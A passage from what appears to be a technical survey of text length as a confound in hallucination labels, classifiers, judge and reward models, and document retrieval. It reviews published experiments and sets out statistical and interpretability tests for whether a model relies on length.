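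Results from mathematics fit this explanation. Althoubi graded answers by exact match after standardising their format, so extra words could not make a correct answer count as wrong. Shorter outputs were still more often right, with AUROCs from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended problems and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi attributes the difference to output length varying much more on open-ended problems, where it follows the problem's difficulty. Outputs that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer may have added to the effect, since they would be very long and wrong. Even so, length can clearly predict errors when the metric is not biased by length.

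Refusals are another possible cause. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't have enough information" as a hallucination, and such a reply is much longer than a one-word answer. When given examples, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in NQ-Open and 924 of the 4,150 in SQuAD, which is about 27% of the answers labelled wrong on each dataset. If every refusal were longer than every correct answer, and length did not otherwise distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, length would have an AUROC of about 0.64. Its actual AUROC is 0.69 on both datasets, so refusals could account for most of its advantage over chance.

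Refusals cannot explain the results for Mistral, though. It refused only 11 of 3,842 questions in TriviaQA, where plain length had its highest score with judge labels, 0.729. The two studies may also have treated refusals the same way. The judge in Santilli and colleagues' study had to label every answer correct or wrong, so it presumably counted refusals as wrong too. The studies' results may differ because refusals are not longer than ordinary answers when all answers are full sentences, but this is also conjecture.

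*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 16 detectors and 17 datasets, excludes refusals from the scoring. Its main results include no length baseline, so they don't show how much excluding refusals matters. Reporting the length baseline with and without refusals would show this.

Both studies used NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, but Santilli and colleagues gave the model the passage containing the answer to each SQuAD question, while *The Illusion of Progress* withheld it. Santilli and colleagues also used SimpleQA, a fourth set of short factual questions.

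The judges differed too, and a judge can itself be biased by length. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a judge model's errors correlated with text length (0.173). If GPT-4o-mini tends to reject long correct answers, the results in *The Illusion of Progress* would make length look like a somewhat better predictor of correctness than it is. That paper compared its judge with people on 200 answers, and the judge agreed with them far more than ROUGE-L did. But it chose the sample to include many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, and it did not report whether the judge's errors depended on length.

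The prompt seems the most likely explanation for Mistral. Running both prompts on the same questions, with the same judge and refusals counted separately, would settle most of these points.

### Long answers have more room for errors

Length can predict labels even when the labels are accurate, if a single error makes a whole answer count as wrong. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of containing an error, in short and long answers alike. A 3-sentence answer then has a 27% chance of containing at least one error, and an 18-sentence answer has an 85% chance.

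Human labels on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that should rely only on supplied documents, show a similar pattern. An answer counts as hallucinated if annotators marked any part of it as unsupported. For Llama-2-13B, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* found that the share of hallucinated answers rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Among the tested signals that didn't use the source documents, token count had the highest AUROC on that model, at 0.75. No automatic metric was involved, so the result can't come from a shared labelling bias.

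*HalluCXR*, the study of AI-written answers about chest X-rays, labels answers by searching for keywords. An answer counts as wrong if it mentions a finding that is not in the patient's record or leaves out one that is. The labels agreed well with human annotations on 250 answers (F1 of 0.959). A model that predicts errors from length alone had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the AI's stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the X-ray raised the AUROC to 0.858. *HalluCXR* concludes from this that length captures most of the predictable risk of error.

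The length-only model's AUROC of 0.843 is puzzling because the paper also reports an AUROC of 0.782 for length itself. The model is a logistic regression, which keeps answers in order of length, so the two values should be almost the same. The paper does not explain the difference, but it could arise if the regressions were fitted only to answers that included a stated confidence.

The type of question may also account for most of length's ability to predict errors. Each X-ray came with three prompts: describe all the findings, give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the image), or say whether one particular finding is present. Averaged over the six AI models, the error rate was 87% for describing findings, 95% for differential diagnoses and 33% for the yes-or-no question. Answers to the yes-or-no question were also by far the shortest, at about 300 characters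 for the models that write free text, compared with nearly 1,900 for a differential diagnosis.

Given these error rates, a predictor based only on which prompt the AI received would have an AUROC of about 0.84, matching the length-only model. The four-feature model improves so little on length alone because length already provides much of the information that question type would add.

Within each type of question, the AUROC of length is 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for targeted questions. Length therefore helps identify the riskier answers when answers are long, because each extra condition is another chance to be wrong. On targeted questions it does slightly worse than chance. *HalluCXR* suggests sending answers above a length threshold to a human reviewer, and the best threshold over all the data was 745 characters. This rule would flag very few answers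 to targeted questions, even though a third of all answers to those questions are wrong.

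## How to test whether a trained model relies on length

Length can predict the labels well even if a trained model doesn't use it. The easiest tests for reliance on length need only the model's existing scores. Stronger tests change the texts or the model.

### Correlating scores with length

The simplest check is to compare how strongly the model's scores and the human labels correlate with text length. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) does this for a language model that grades essays. In the ASAP 2.0 collection, the human scores had a correlation of 0.71 with length, and the model did not over-reward length relative to the human graders. In the ELLIPSE collection, the model's correlation was 0.33, somewhat higher than the human one. The paper suggests that on ASAP 2.0 the model followed the rubric while people confused length with quality. But random errors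 in the model's scores would also lower their correlation with length.

The comparison is more useful with the label held fixed. If $M$ is the model's score, $L$ the length and $Y$ the label, the partial correlation is

$$r_{ML\cdot Y} = \frac{r_{ML} - r_{MY}\,r_{LY}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MY}^2)(1-r_{LY}^2)}}$$

Suppose the human grades have a correlation of 0.71 with length and 0.8 with the model's scores. If the model's scores are related to length only through the grade, their correlation with length will be about 0.57 ($0.8 \times 0.71$), and their partial correlation with length, controlling for the grade, will be 0.

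A positive partial correlation doesn't prove reliance on length, because labels contain errors. Suppose true quality has a correlation of 0.7 with length and 0.9 with the human grade, and the errors in the grade are random. The grade then has a correlation of 0.63 with length. Controlling for the human grade, a perfect grader, whose scores equal true quality, would have a partial correlation of 0.39 with length, because longer essays within each grade are slightly better on average.

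### Splitting the test set

Another easy test splits the test set by whether length predicts the correct label. The researcher uses the training data to find the rule that best predicts labels from length alone, then applies it to the test texts. The texts it labels correctly form the agreeing set, and the rest form the reversed set. A model that relies on length should do worse on the reversed set, while one that doesn't should do about equally well on both.

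Baillargeon and Lamontagne used this test on positive and negative reviews from Amazon and Yelp and on two inference datasets, MultiNLI (MNLI) and QNLI, which pairs questions with possible answers. They discarded training texts until the classes no longer overlapped in length. On Yelp, for example, they kept only the positive reviews below 127 tokens and the negative reviews above 127. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the full data and on the altered data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

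| Dataset | Full data: all | Full data: agreeing | Full data: reversed | Altered data: all | Altered data: agreeing | Altered data: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.1 | 53.4 | 100 | 0 |
| Yelp | 97.6 | 98.0 | 97.1 | 56.0 | 100 | 0 |
| MNLI | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 34.1 | 100 | 13.3 |
| QNLI | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 46.3 | 100 | 0 |

The model trained on the full data is needed as a control, because without it a gap between the two test sets could mean that one contains harder texts. That model scored 97.1% on the reversed Yelp reviews, so those reviews are not much harder than the rest.

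On three of the datasets, the altered model got every agreeing text right and every reversed text wrong, as a length rule would. Its accuracy therefore equals the share of test texts that the length rule gets right, which is 53.4% for Amazon and 56.0% for Yelp. Even with the review thresholds that Baillargeon and Lamontagne chose to make a length-only classifier as accurate as possible, length was nearly useless in the full data, which explains why the models trained on that data show no sign of relying on it.

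On MNLI, a rule based only on length would get every reversed pair wrong. The model got 13.3% right, so it also used something else, but it still did much worse than random guessing among three classes.

An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the altered training data, would have contained only agreeing texts, so the model would have scored 100%.

### How much overlap protects a model

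Classes in real datasets usually overlap in length, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne repeated the experiment with different overlap ratios. The overlap ratio is the share of examples whose lengths fall in the range the classes have in common. To get a 50% overlap on Yelp, they kept positive reviews of fewer than 230 tokens and negative reviews of more than 90. The table again gives accuracy in percent.

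| Overlap ratio | Amazon: all | Amazon: agreeing | Amazon: reversed | Yelp: all | Yelp: agreeing | Yelp: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data (92% and 88%) | 95 | 95 | 94 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| 80% | 88 | 97 | 77 | 94 | 99 | 89 |
| 50% | 70 | 98 | 38 | 75 | 99 | 43 |
| 25% | 60 | 99 | 15 | 64 | 100 | 19 |
| 0% | 53 | 100 | 0 | 56 | 100 | 0 |

At 50% overlap on Yelp, half of the training reviews had lengths that occurred in both classes, so length alone could not determine their labels. The model still misclassified most of the reversed reviews.

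Baillargeon and Lamontagne recommend the overlap ratio as a simple estimate of how serious the problem is in a dataset. It is only a rough guide, since at 80% overlap the reversed score was 89% on Yelp but 77% on Amazon. They also give no formula for it, which makes it harder to reproduce than the AUROC of length. The ratio seems to reflect the shape of the two length distributions as well as their range, since it is 88% on the full Yelp data even though neither class excludes any length.

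All of these figures come from single training runs, and Baillargeon and Lamontagne created the confound themselves. A sharp cut-off at a fixed number of tokens is probably easier to learn than most natural differences in length. The experiments therefore show that a transformer can rely almost completely on length, but not how often this happens with real data.

### Other architectures and parts of the model

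The result doesn't depend on one architecture. With no overlap on Yelp, a larger RoBERTa, ELECTRA (which has a different pretraining task) and BigBird (which accepts longer texts) also scored 100% on agreeing reviews and close to 0% on reversed ones. The paper gives reversed scores between 0.001% and 0.023%, but these are probably fractions mislabelled as percentages (0.1% to 2.3%), because overall accuracy varied by 1.2 percentage points between the models.

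To find where RoBERTa learns to use length, Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained one part of it at a time on altered data:

| Part trained | All | Agreeing | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer, which turns tokens and positions into vectors | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Encoder, the 12 transformer layers | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Classification head, which turns the summary vector into a label | 77% | 98% | 51% |

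When only the embedding layer was trained, it did not learn length, which was surprising because it contains the position vectors. But the scores were also near chance on every test set, so the model had learned little about content either. The result is therefore almost no evidence about which part of the model learns length.

The result for the classification head shows that the pretrained encoder's output already contained information about length, or something closely related to it, before any training on reviews, because the head can only use what the encoder gives it. With only the head trained, the model also kept some ability to judge content, scoring 51% on the reversed reviews instead of 0%.

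Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested newer and larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 200 examples, taking the longest from one class and the shortest from the other. They measured accuracy in six length bins and averaged the results over four trials. Accuracy fell on texts whose length did not match the training examples from their class.

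The same thing happened without fine-tuning when the prompt contained 16 such examples. The effect generally began at around 8 examples, and on one dataset a difference of about three tokens between the class averages was enough. Model size made no consistent difference across models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Schoch and Ji also created the confound themselves, by choosing examples from the extremes of length.

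### Comparing texts of equal length

Splitting texts into agreeing and reversed groups requires class labels and a rule that predicts them from length. Length matching works with any score or label, because it only requires comparing texts of nearly equal length. A quick way to do this is to sort the texts into a few length groups and repeat the analysis within each.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) tests whether a classifier that uses measurements of writing style relies on length. The paper removed the two features that measure length directly, split the texts into quarters by word count and refitted the classifier within each, and separately dropped the longest outputs. Lexical diversity was the most important feature in every quarter, and dropping the longest outputs lowered accuracy only from 91.74% to 91.64%. But text length still varies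 within a quarter, and many measures of lexical diversity depend on length.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe measured how badly such coarse groups can fail. They tested whether language models pick out the same sentences that readers highlight on web pages. Both work for Glasp, which runs the highlighting service, so they have an interest in showing that highlights are useful data. Their 120 documents each had highlights from at least 12 readers. They counted roughly the most-highlighted 15% of sentences in each document as marked, or 2,101 of 14,705 sentences in total. Each method had to keep 20% of the sentences in a document.

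Readers tend to highlight sentences that are long or come early. A method that simply keeps the longest sentences will therefore seem to agree with readers. To correct for this, Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared each marked sentence $i$ with a set $M(i)$ of unmarked sentences from the same document. A match had to be within 0.05 of the marked sentence in relative position and within 0.05 in length rank, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If $S_d$ is the set of marked sentences in document $d$ and $K$ the set that the method keeps, the estimate for the document is

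$$E_d = \frac{1}{|S_d|}\sum_{i\in S_d}\left(\mathbf{1}[i\in K] - \frac{1}{|M(i)|}\sum_{j\in M(i)}\mathbf{1}[j\in K]\right)$$

If a method keeps a marked sentence and one of its two matches, the marked sentence contributes $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A method that uses only position and length should keep marked sentences and their matches equally often, so its average should be close to 0.

### Checking the control on data with no effect

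Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested this correction by creating artificial methods that chose sentences by position and length alone, so any apparent agreement with readers beyond those two factors was a false positive. They ran 200 simulations for each of four kinds of artificial method and compared matching with three coarser controls. The false-positive rate should have been 2.5%.

| Control | Strong preference for early sentences | Imitating a centrality method | Imitating a language model | No preference |
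|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups by position | 36.5% | 28.0% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
| Three groups by length | 100% | 4.5% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Five position groups × three length groups | 13.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Matching | 4.5% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |

(A centrality method keeps the sentences most similar to the rest of the document. "Imitating" means that the artificial method depended on position and length as strongly as the real one.)

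Grouping by position fails because sentences in the same group still differ in length. If readers mark the longer ones and the method keeps the longer ones, they agree regardless of content. Grouping by length alone has a similar problem, because sentences in the same group still differ in position. Nakayashiki and Watanabe withdrew the 100% result as evidence against grouping by length because the simulated preference was unrealistically strong. Matching was the most consistent control, but its error rate was still about two to three times what it should have been.

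The next table gives each real method's preference for marked sentences, with 95% intervals for the matched estimates.

| Method | Before matching | After matching | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | −0.005 | +0.009 | −0.045 to +0.060 |
| First sentences | +0.097 | +0.003 | −0.012 to +0.018 |
| Longest sentences | +0.064 | +0.015 | −0.005 to +0.043 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.224 | +0.196 | +0.148 to +0.239 |
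| Claude Opus 5 | +0.266 | +0.213 | +0.156 to +0.271 |

Matching removed most of the length method's apparent agreement with readers but almost none of GPT-5.4's. For comparison, a single human reader scored +0.182 at predicting what the other readers had highlighted, on the 92 documents where a reader had marked enough sentences.

After matching, GPT-5.4 still tended to keep sentences with more words, so length, or something related to it, affects its choices. But length can't explain its agreement with readers, because marked sentences and their matches had almost the same number of words. Finding out whether a model's score responds to length requires a different test.

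Matching also discards a lot of data. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found no match for 797 marked sentences (37.9%), and 15 documents dropped out entirely. The unmatched sentences tended to be unusually long or short, or to come from smaller documents. GPT-5.4 kept 39.0% of them, compared with 38.4% of the matched ones, so excluding them probably did not distort the result. A stricter tolerance of 0.03 lowered the estimate for GPT-5.4 to +0.160.

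### Editing length without changing meaning

Even matched texts differ in content. Editing a text instead lets us compare two versions of it. If the edit changes only length, any change in the score must be due to length.

A small test can reveal a strong preference for longer text. *What to Edit Next* (2026) tested a model that scores suggestions for editing an image and was meant to reflect users' clicks. The researchers padded ten suggestions with unnecessary words, and the model scored the padded version higher all ten times. If the model were equally likely to score either version higher, this would happen about once in a thousand tries.

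Edits that change a text's length rarely change only its length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model write wordier versions of answers to 100 questions from chatbot users. They tested judge models and reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer and help to train chatbots. The models preferred the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. But in the paper's example, the wordier answer about exercise adds that people should do it for at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, so a model could prefer that answer for the added information rather than its length.

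Bharadwaj and colleagues also collected three human judgements of each edited pair. If people prefer the wordier answer 60% of the time, a model that does the same may be responding to something worthwhile. Disagreement between the model and people about the same pairs is the sign of a problem.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used two kinds of edit to separate a taste for length from a taste for completeness. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better. In 25 more, one answer was complete and the other cut off. For the expansions, Soumik subtracted the share of pairs in which the judge chose the shorter answer from the share in which it chose the longer one:

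| Judge model | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore recognise when a longer answer was better, but they did not reward padding. But −0.12 is a net difference of only six out of 50 pairs, which may be chance.

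### Checking that the edits are fair

The most careful check on whether two versions are equally good comes from machine translation. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested programs that rate translations without a reference translation. They generated a shorter and a longer translation of each passage, and two professional annotators per language pair compared them without being told which was meant to be shorter. Zhang and colleagues kept only the 1,759 pairs that both annotators judged equal in quality.

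An unbiased program should choose the shorter version half the time. Three programs trained on human ratings chose it more often, with averages between 50.4% and 60.4%. Two small language models were close to 50%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the shorter version only 40.6% of the time for translations from English and 42.2% for translations into English. Most of the pairs differed by 20 tokens or fewer, so larger differences in length might have produced stronger preferences.

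The same paper also lengthened texts by adding content. It took one professionally translated segment of a document and appended the next four, all supposedly free of errors. All six rating programs scored the five-segment passages lower than the single segments, by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100 depending on the program and language. One of these programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is from the same family as the model that favoured longer wording. Adding correct content and using more words for the same content can therefore have opposite effects on similar models, so they need separate tests.

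Zhang and colleagues traced the penalty in one model, MetricX-24, to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors. Larger versions were no less biased. When the researchers retrained MetricX-24 to predict errors per unit of length, the penalty shrank for longer passages.

If human checks are too expensive, automatic ones can remove the worst edits. *DynaCF* (2026) shortens an answer only if it is much longer than the one it is compared with, then rejects the edit if too few of the original words remain. The limits are stricter for mathematics and code, where a small change can make a correct answer wrong, and there the edit must also keep every number.

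Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for side effects of editing by rewriting each text twice. A language model that shortens a text may also fix its spelling, so comparing the original with the shortened version would measure both changes. Instead, they shorten a long text, lengthen the result again, and compare the two rewritten versions:

$$\text{effect of length} = R(\text{shortened, then lengthened}) - R(\text{shortened})$$

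where $R$ is the score from the model being tested. Both versions now have corrected spelling, so that side effect cancels out. For texts that start out short, the order of the edits is reversed.

One experiment compared three estimates of how length affects the scores of a DistilBERT model trained to recognise positive film reviews, a task that should not depend much on length. Reviews were selected so that longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The plain difference in average scores between long and short reviews grew with this correlation, as if the model were rewarding length. Rewriting the reviews once to change their length gave an estimated effect near zero that drifted downwards as the correlation increased. Rewriting them twice kept the estimate near zero throughout.

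Rewriting twice also gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than comparing averages did on several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may be an artefact of how researchers measured it.

The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, which is doubtful for length. Shortening a text can remove details that lengthening it cannot restore, and lengthening may add new ones. The measured effect could then include differences in content as well as length.

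### Disagreement about current judge models

Recent results conflict on whether judge models still favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. It suggests that this bias has shrunk substantially over two generations of models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) rewrote answers and found a verbosity bias in all five 2026 language models it tested as judges.

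The difference may come from the measurements. *Reliability without Validity* used a single set of instructions and a fixed measure based on differences in length, and warns against generalising beyond that setting. The rewriting study acknowledges that some of its rewrites may have changed more than the intended cue, and that only human judgements of the same items could settle whether they did. For another bias it tested, towards emotional wording, 90% of the variation in changed verdicts depended on the item and not on the judge, with some rewrites changing almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. A claim that a judge has or lacks length bias therefore means little without a description of the edits used to test it.

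### Testing on data with other lengths

A model that relies on length should also fail on a new dataset where length is unrelated to the label. Haroon's Urdu model failed such a test by labeling nearly every article in a second corpus fake, but the corpora also differed in topic and style. The test uses natural texts and can reveal a problem, but it cannot identify length as the cause.

A better transfer test changes only the lengths. In Baillargeon and Lamontagne's Yelp test, all of the reviews came from the same source, and the altered model got 56% on the full test set, compared with 98% for the model trained on the full data. With two different corpora, a researcher can train a second model on texts from the first corpus, using as many as the original model did but choosing them so that the classes have equal lengths. If both models fail on the second corpus, length is probably not the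 main reason, but it is a much more likely cause if only the original model fails.

### Probing the model's internal vectors

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as text length, from the internal vectors of a larger model. If it succeeds, the vectors encode length, but the larger model may not use length for its task.

A model can represent a text's length without using it to compute a score. For example, suppose a model represents each text by the vector $h = (c, \ell)$, where $c$ is the quality of its content and $\ell$ is its length, and computes its score as $1 \times c + 0 \times \ell$. A probe can recover the length perfectly from the second number, but changing that number never changes the score.

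Finding length inside a classifier with a probe is weak evidence that the classifier learned it as a shortcut, because language models encode length by default. *LARFT* (2026) trained probes on each layer of several language models to predict the length of a finished answer from the vector at the last token. The probes succeeded even in the early layers.

A model that uses length may stop using it partway through its layers. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) asked a model to write sentences of a given length, then copied the vector at the word naming the unit of length from one prompt into another that asked for a different length. Copying it at layers up to 18 could change the sentence's length, but copying it at later layers had almost no effect. A probe that found length at that word in layer 25 would therefore have found information that the model no longer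 used there.

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for overlap between the features that encode length and those that matter for a task. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's vectors into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. They compared the longest and shortest tenths of human texts in each subject area and kept the features that differed most in every area. At layer 16, this left two features, and neither was among the best for detecting AI-written text. (The main text says that two of the best detection features are very sensitive to sentence length, but the appendix lists those two under punctuation anomalies instead.)

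This suggests that Kuznetsov and colleagues' detector did not depend mainly on length, but it could still have picked up length from features that were not on their list. They summed each feature's values over all the tokens in a text, and those values are never negative, so almost any feature will tend to have a higher total in a longer text.

### Removing length from the model

To show that a model uses the length information it encodes, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for text generation and found that adjusting the units most closely linked to length changed how much the model wrote. For a classifier or ranker, the usual method is to find and remove the direction in the vectors that best distinguishes long texts from short ones.

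Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, combined this with edited texts. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they collected a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). They then had a language model expand the correct answers to about 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is the original or the expanded version.

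All five reward models they tested failed this test, but not in the same direction. The oldest, based on a transformer called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually chose correctly when it was long. Several newer models did worse with the long version, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. If lengthening the correct answers introduced mistakes, though, some of the lower scores would be deserved.

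Fein and colleagues then took the average difference between the internal vectors $h$ of long and short correct answers, scaled it to a unit vector $p$, and removed that direction:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The gap between the long and short versions shrank, and accuracy on the short ones did not fall. This shows that the direction affected the reward and was not merely readable. The expanded answers also differ in style, so the direction may represent wordiness in general and not just length.

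Two checks make a removal test more reliable. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that removing one direction often leaves the information readable from others, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the model ignores length. Training a new probe after the removal shows whether length is still readable. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) also removes the same number of random directions for comparison, because any damage to the vectors can lower a score.

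If length and label are strongly linked in the training data, a direction that distinguishes long texts from short ones will also distinguish the classes. Removing it could hurt even a model that uses only content. Fein and colleagues avoided this by computing the direction from pairs of correct answers to the same question. For a classifier, the direction should likewise be computed from long and short texts of the same class.

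## Document length in search: normalised scores and retrievers that favour short texts

Search engines have corrected for document length for decades, because a simple count of matching words favours long documents. Singhal, Buckley and Mitra (1996) explain in *Pivoted Document Length Normalization* that long documents repeat words more often, which raises the count for each query word, and contain more distinct words, so they match more queries.

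Long documents may deserve some of this advantage. *Pivoted normalized document length*, part of a 2008 textbook, sorts them roughly into those that repeat the same content and those that cover several topics. Dividing every word's count by the document's length is fair to repetitive documents because it cancels out the repetition, but it penalises a document on one topic too heavily for also discussing others. Search formulas therefore tend to correct only partly for length.

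### BM25

BM25, the keyword formula that often picks the candidates for a neural ranker, has an adjustable length correction. Its score for document $d$ and query $q$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(d,q) = \sum_{t \in q} \log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}_t} \times \frac{(k_1+1)\,\mathrm{tf}}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L_d}{L_{ave}}\right)+\mathrm{tf}}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, $\mathrm{df}_t$ the number that contain the word $t$, $\mathrm{tf}$ the number of times $t$ occurs in $d$, $L_d$ the length of $d$ and $L_{ave}$ the average length. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repetition stops helping: however often a word occurs, the fraction stays below $k_1+1$.

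The parameter $b$ sets the strength of the length correction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). *Okapi BM25*, from the same textbook, recommends tuning $b$ and $k_1$ on separate queries, or otherwise using $b = 0.75$ and a $k_1$ between 1.2 and 2.

Let $B = 1-b+b\,L_d/L_{ave}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $B$ shows that BM25 in effect replaces the count $\mathrm{tf}$ with $\mathrm{tf}/B$. Suppose the average document has 300 words, $k_1$ is 1.2, and the query is a single word that occurs twice in a document of 100 words and four times in one of 900. The table leaves out the logarithm, which is the same for both documents.

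| | Short document | Long document |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 100 | 900 |
| Occurrences of the query word | 2 | 4 |
| Adjusted count, $b = 0$ | 2 | 4 |
| Score, $b = 0$ | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| Adjusted count, $b = 0.75$ | 4 | 1.6 |
| Score, $b = 0.75$ | 1.69 | 1.26 |

Without length normalisation, the long document ranks higher. Setting $b = 0.75$ reverses the order, because two occurrences in 100 words then count as much as four in a document of average length.

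The correction can be too strong for very long documents. If the long document had 30,000 words and still contained the word only four times, its score at $b = 0.75$ would be 0.09, hardly more than the zero it would get without the word. *Lower Bounding Term Frequency Normalization* (2011) proposes a lower limit on what a matching word can contribute, which works with several search formulas.

### Tuning the score to follow relevance

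Singhal and colleagues measured how relevance varies with length to find out how strong the correction should be. They used 50 queries and 741,856 documents from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. They sorted the documents by length into 742 bins, almost all with 1,000 documents. For each bin, they calculated its share of the 9,805 relevant results and its share of the results that a search method returned. They expected a method to work best when the two shares were close at every length.

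The method they tested first was cosine normalisation, which divides a document's word weights by the square root of the sum of their squares. It returned short documents more often than their relevance justified and long ones less often. Singhal and colleagues call the length at which the two curves cross the pivot. They then adjusted the divisor:

$$\text{new divisor} = (1-\text{slope}) \times \text{pivot} + \text{slope} \times \text{old divisor}$$

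A slope below 1 increases the divisor for short documents, which lowers their scores, and reduces it for long documents, which raises theirs. If the pivot is the average divisor and the slope is 0.7, a divisor of half the average rises to 0.65 times the average, and a divisor of twice the average falls to 1.7 times. The $B$ in BM25 has the same form, with $b$ as the slope.

With the best slope for these queries, the adjusted method raised average precision, a metric that rewards placing relevant documents early, from 0.284 to 0.317. A slope chosen on 150 other queries did almost as well, at 0.314. But the method now returned far too many extremely long documents, those more than about six times the average size, because the cosine divisor grows too slowly with length. Replacing that divisor with the number of different words in the document fixed this and raised average precision to 0.336.

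Pivoted normalisation treats length as evidence about relevance. The curve of relevance by length is in effect a binned length baseline, and the method tunes the score to follow that curve instead of flattening it. The tuning depends on the relevance judgments, so if the assessors preferred long documents for their own sake, the score would reproduce that preference. The right curve also depends on the collection. The textbook gives the example of a customer-service site's answers to common questions, where length may have little to do with relevance.

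### The Touché 2020 argument search test

Neural retrieval models usually have no setting like $b$. Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, investigated Touché 2020, a test on which such models did surprisingly badly. It is part of BEIR, a benchmark of how well retrieval models work on tasks they were not trained for. The test has 49 queries on controversial questions, such as whether to ban bottled water, and 382,545 arguments from debating websites. Each argument has a title that states a conclusion and a body that should give reasons for it.

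On one BEIR dataset, BM25 scored 0.367 on nDCG@10, which measures ranking quality in the first ten results. Thakur and colleagues list published scores for 23 neural models on that dataset, all lower, from 0.156 to 0.342. Neural models beat BM25 on most of the other BEIR datasets.

To find out why, they examined the results of BM25 and five neural models. Three of the neural models, DRAGON+, Contriever and TAS-B, are dense retrievers, which turn the query and each document into single vectors and compare them. SPLADEv2 represents each text as weights over the vocabulary, and CITADEL+ keeps several vectors per text.

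The top ten arguments returned by the neural models averaged fewer than 350 words, compared with more than 600 for BM25. Many were hardly arguments. For a query about privatising social security, the first result from DRAGON+ had a title close to the query and only the word "Pass" as its body. Thakur and colleagues measured the share of each system's top ten results that had under 20 words and were either non-relevant or unjudged. It was 51.6% for TAS-B, 35.9% for Contriever, 26.5% for DRAGON+, 14.6% for SPLADEv2, 4.5% for CITADEL+ and 0.8% for BM25. They suspect that a short text that mostly repeats the query ends up with a vector close to the query's.

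The six systems ranked in the same order by length of results as by nDCG@10, a Spearman correlation of 1.0. Two unrelated orderings of six systems would match only once in 720 times, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance. But six systems are too few to separate the effect of length from that of their other differences. The three dense retrievers had the shortest results and the lowest scores, and any other weakness of dense retrievers would produce much the same pattern.

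Thakur and colleagues also changed the texts without retraining the models. They first lengthened every argument by appending ten machine-generated queries, which added irrelevant questions to bodies such as "They are bad". This helped TAS-B but made little difference to most of the other models.

They then replaced long arguments with summaries by GPT-3.5, which raised the scores of DRAGON+ and CITADEL+ and lowered BM25's. But they summarised only the 2,214 arguments that already had relevance judgments, because summarising the whole collection would have cost too much. Unjudged arguments count as non-relevant, so a model that favours short texts would score higher simply because it ranked the shortened, judged arguments above unjudged ones.

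### Repairing the test

Thakur and colleagues repaired the test in two steps. They first dropped all the titles and removed every argument whose body had fewer than 20 words, which left 303,732 arguments. This discarded 429 relevance judgments, of which 382 were "non-relevant" and 16 "highly relevant", so very short texts were rarely good answers.

The second problem was missing judgments. The organisers of Touché had collected judgments only for the top five results of 12 submitted rankings, most of which used keyword methods. As a result, more than half of the top ten results of every system that Thakur and colleagues tested were unjudged. Thakur and colleagues hired annotators with debating experience, who judged 1,064 more results and found 78% of them relevant. Agreement between the annotators was modest (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which is common for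 judgments about arguments.

| System | Original | After cleaning | After cleaning and new judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
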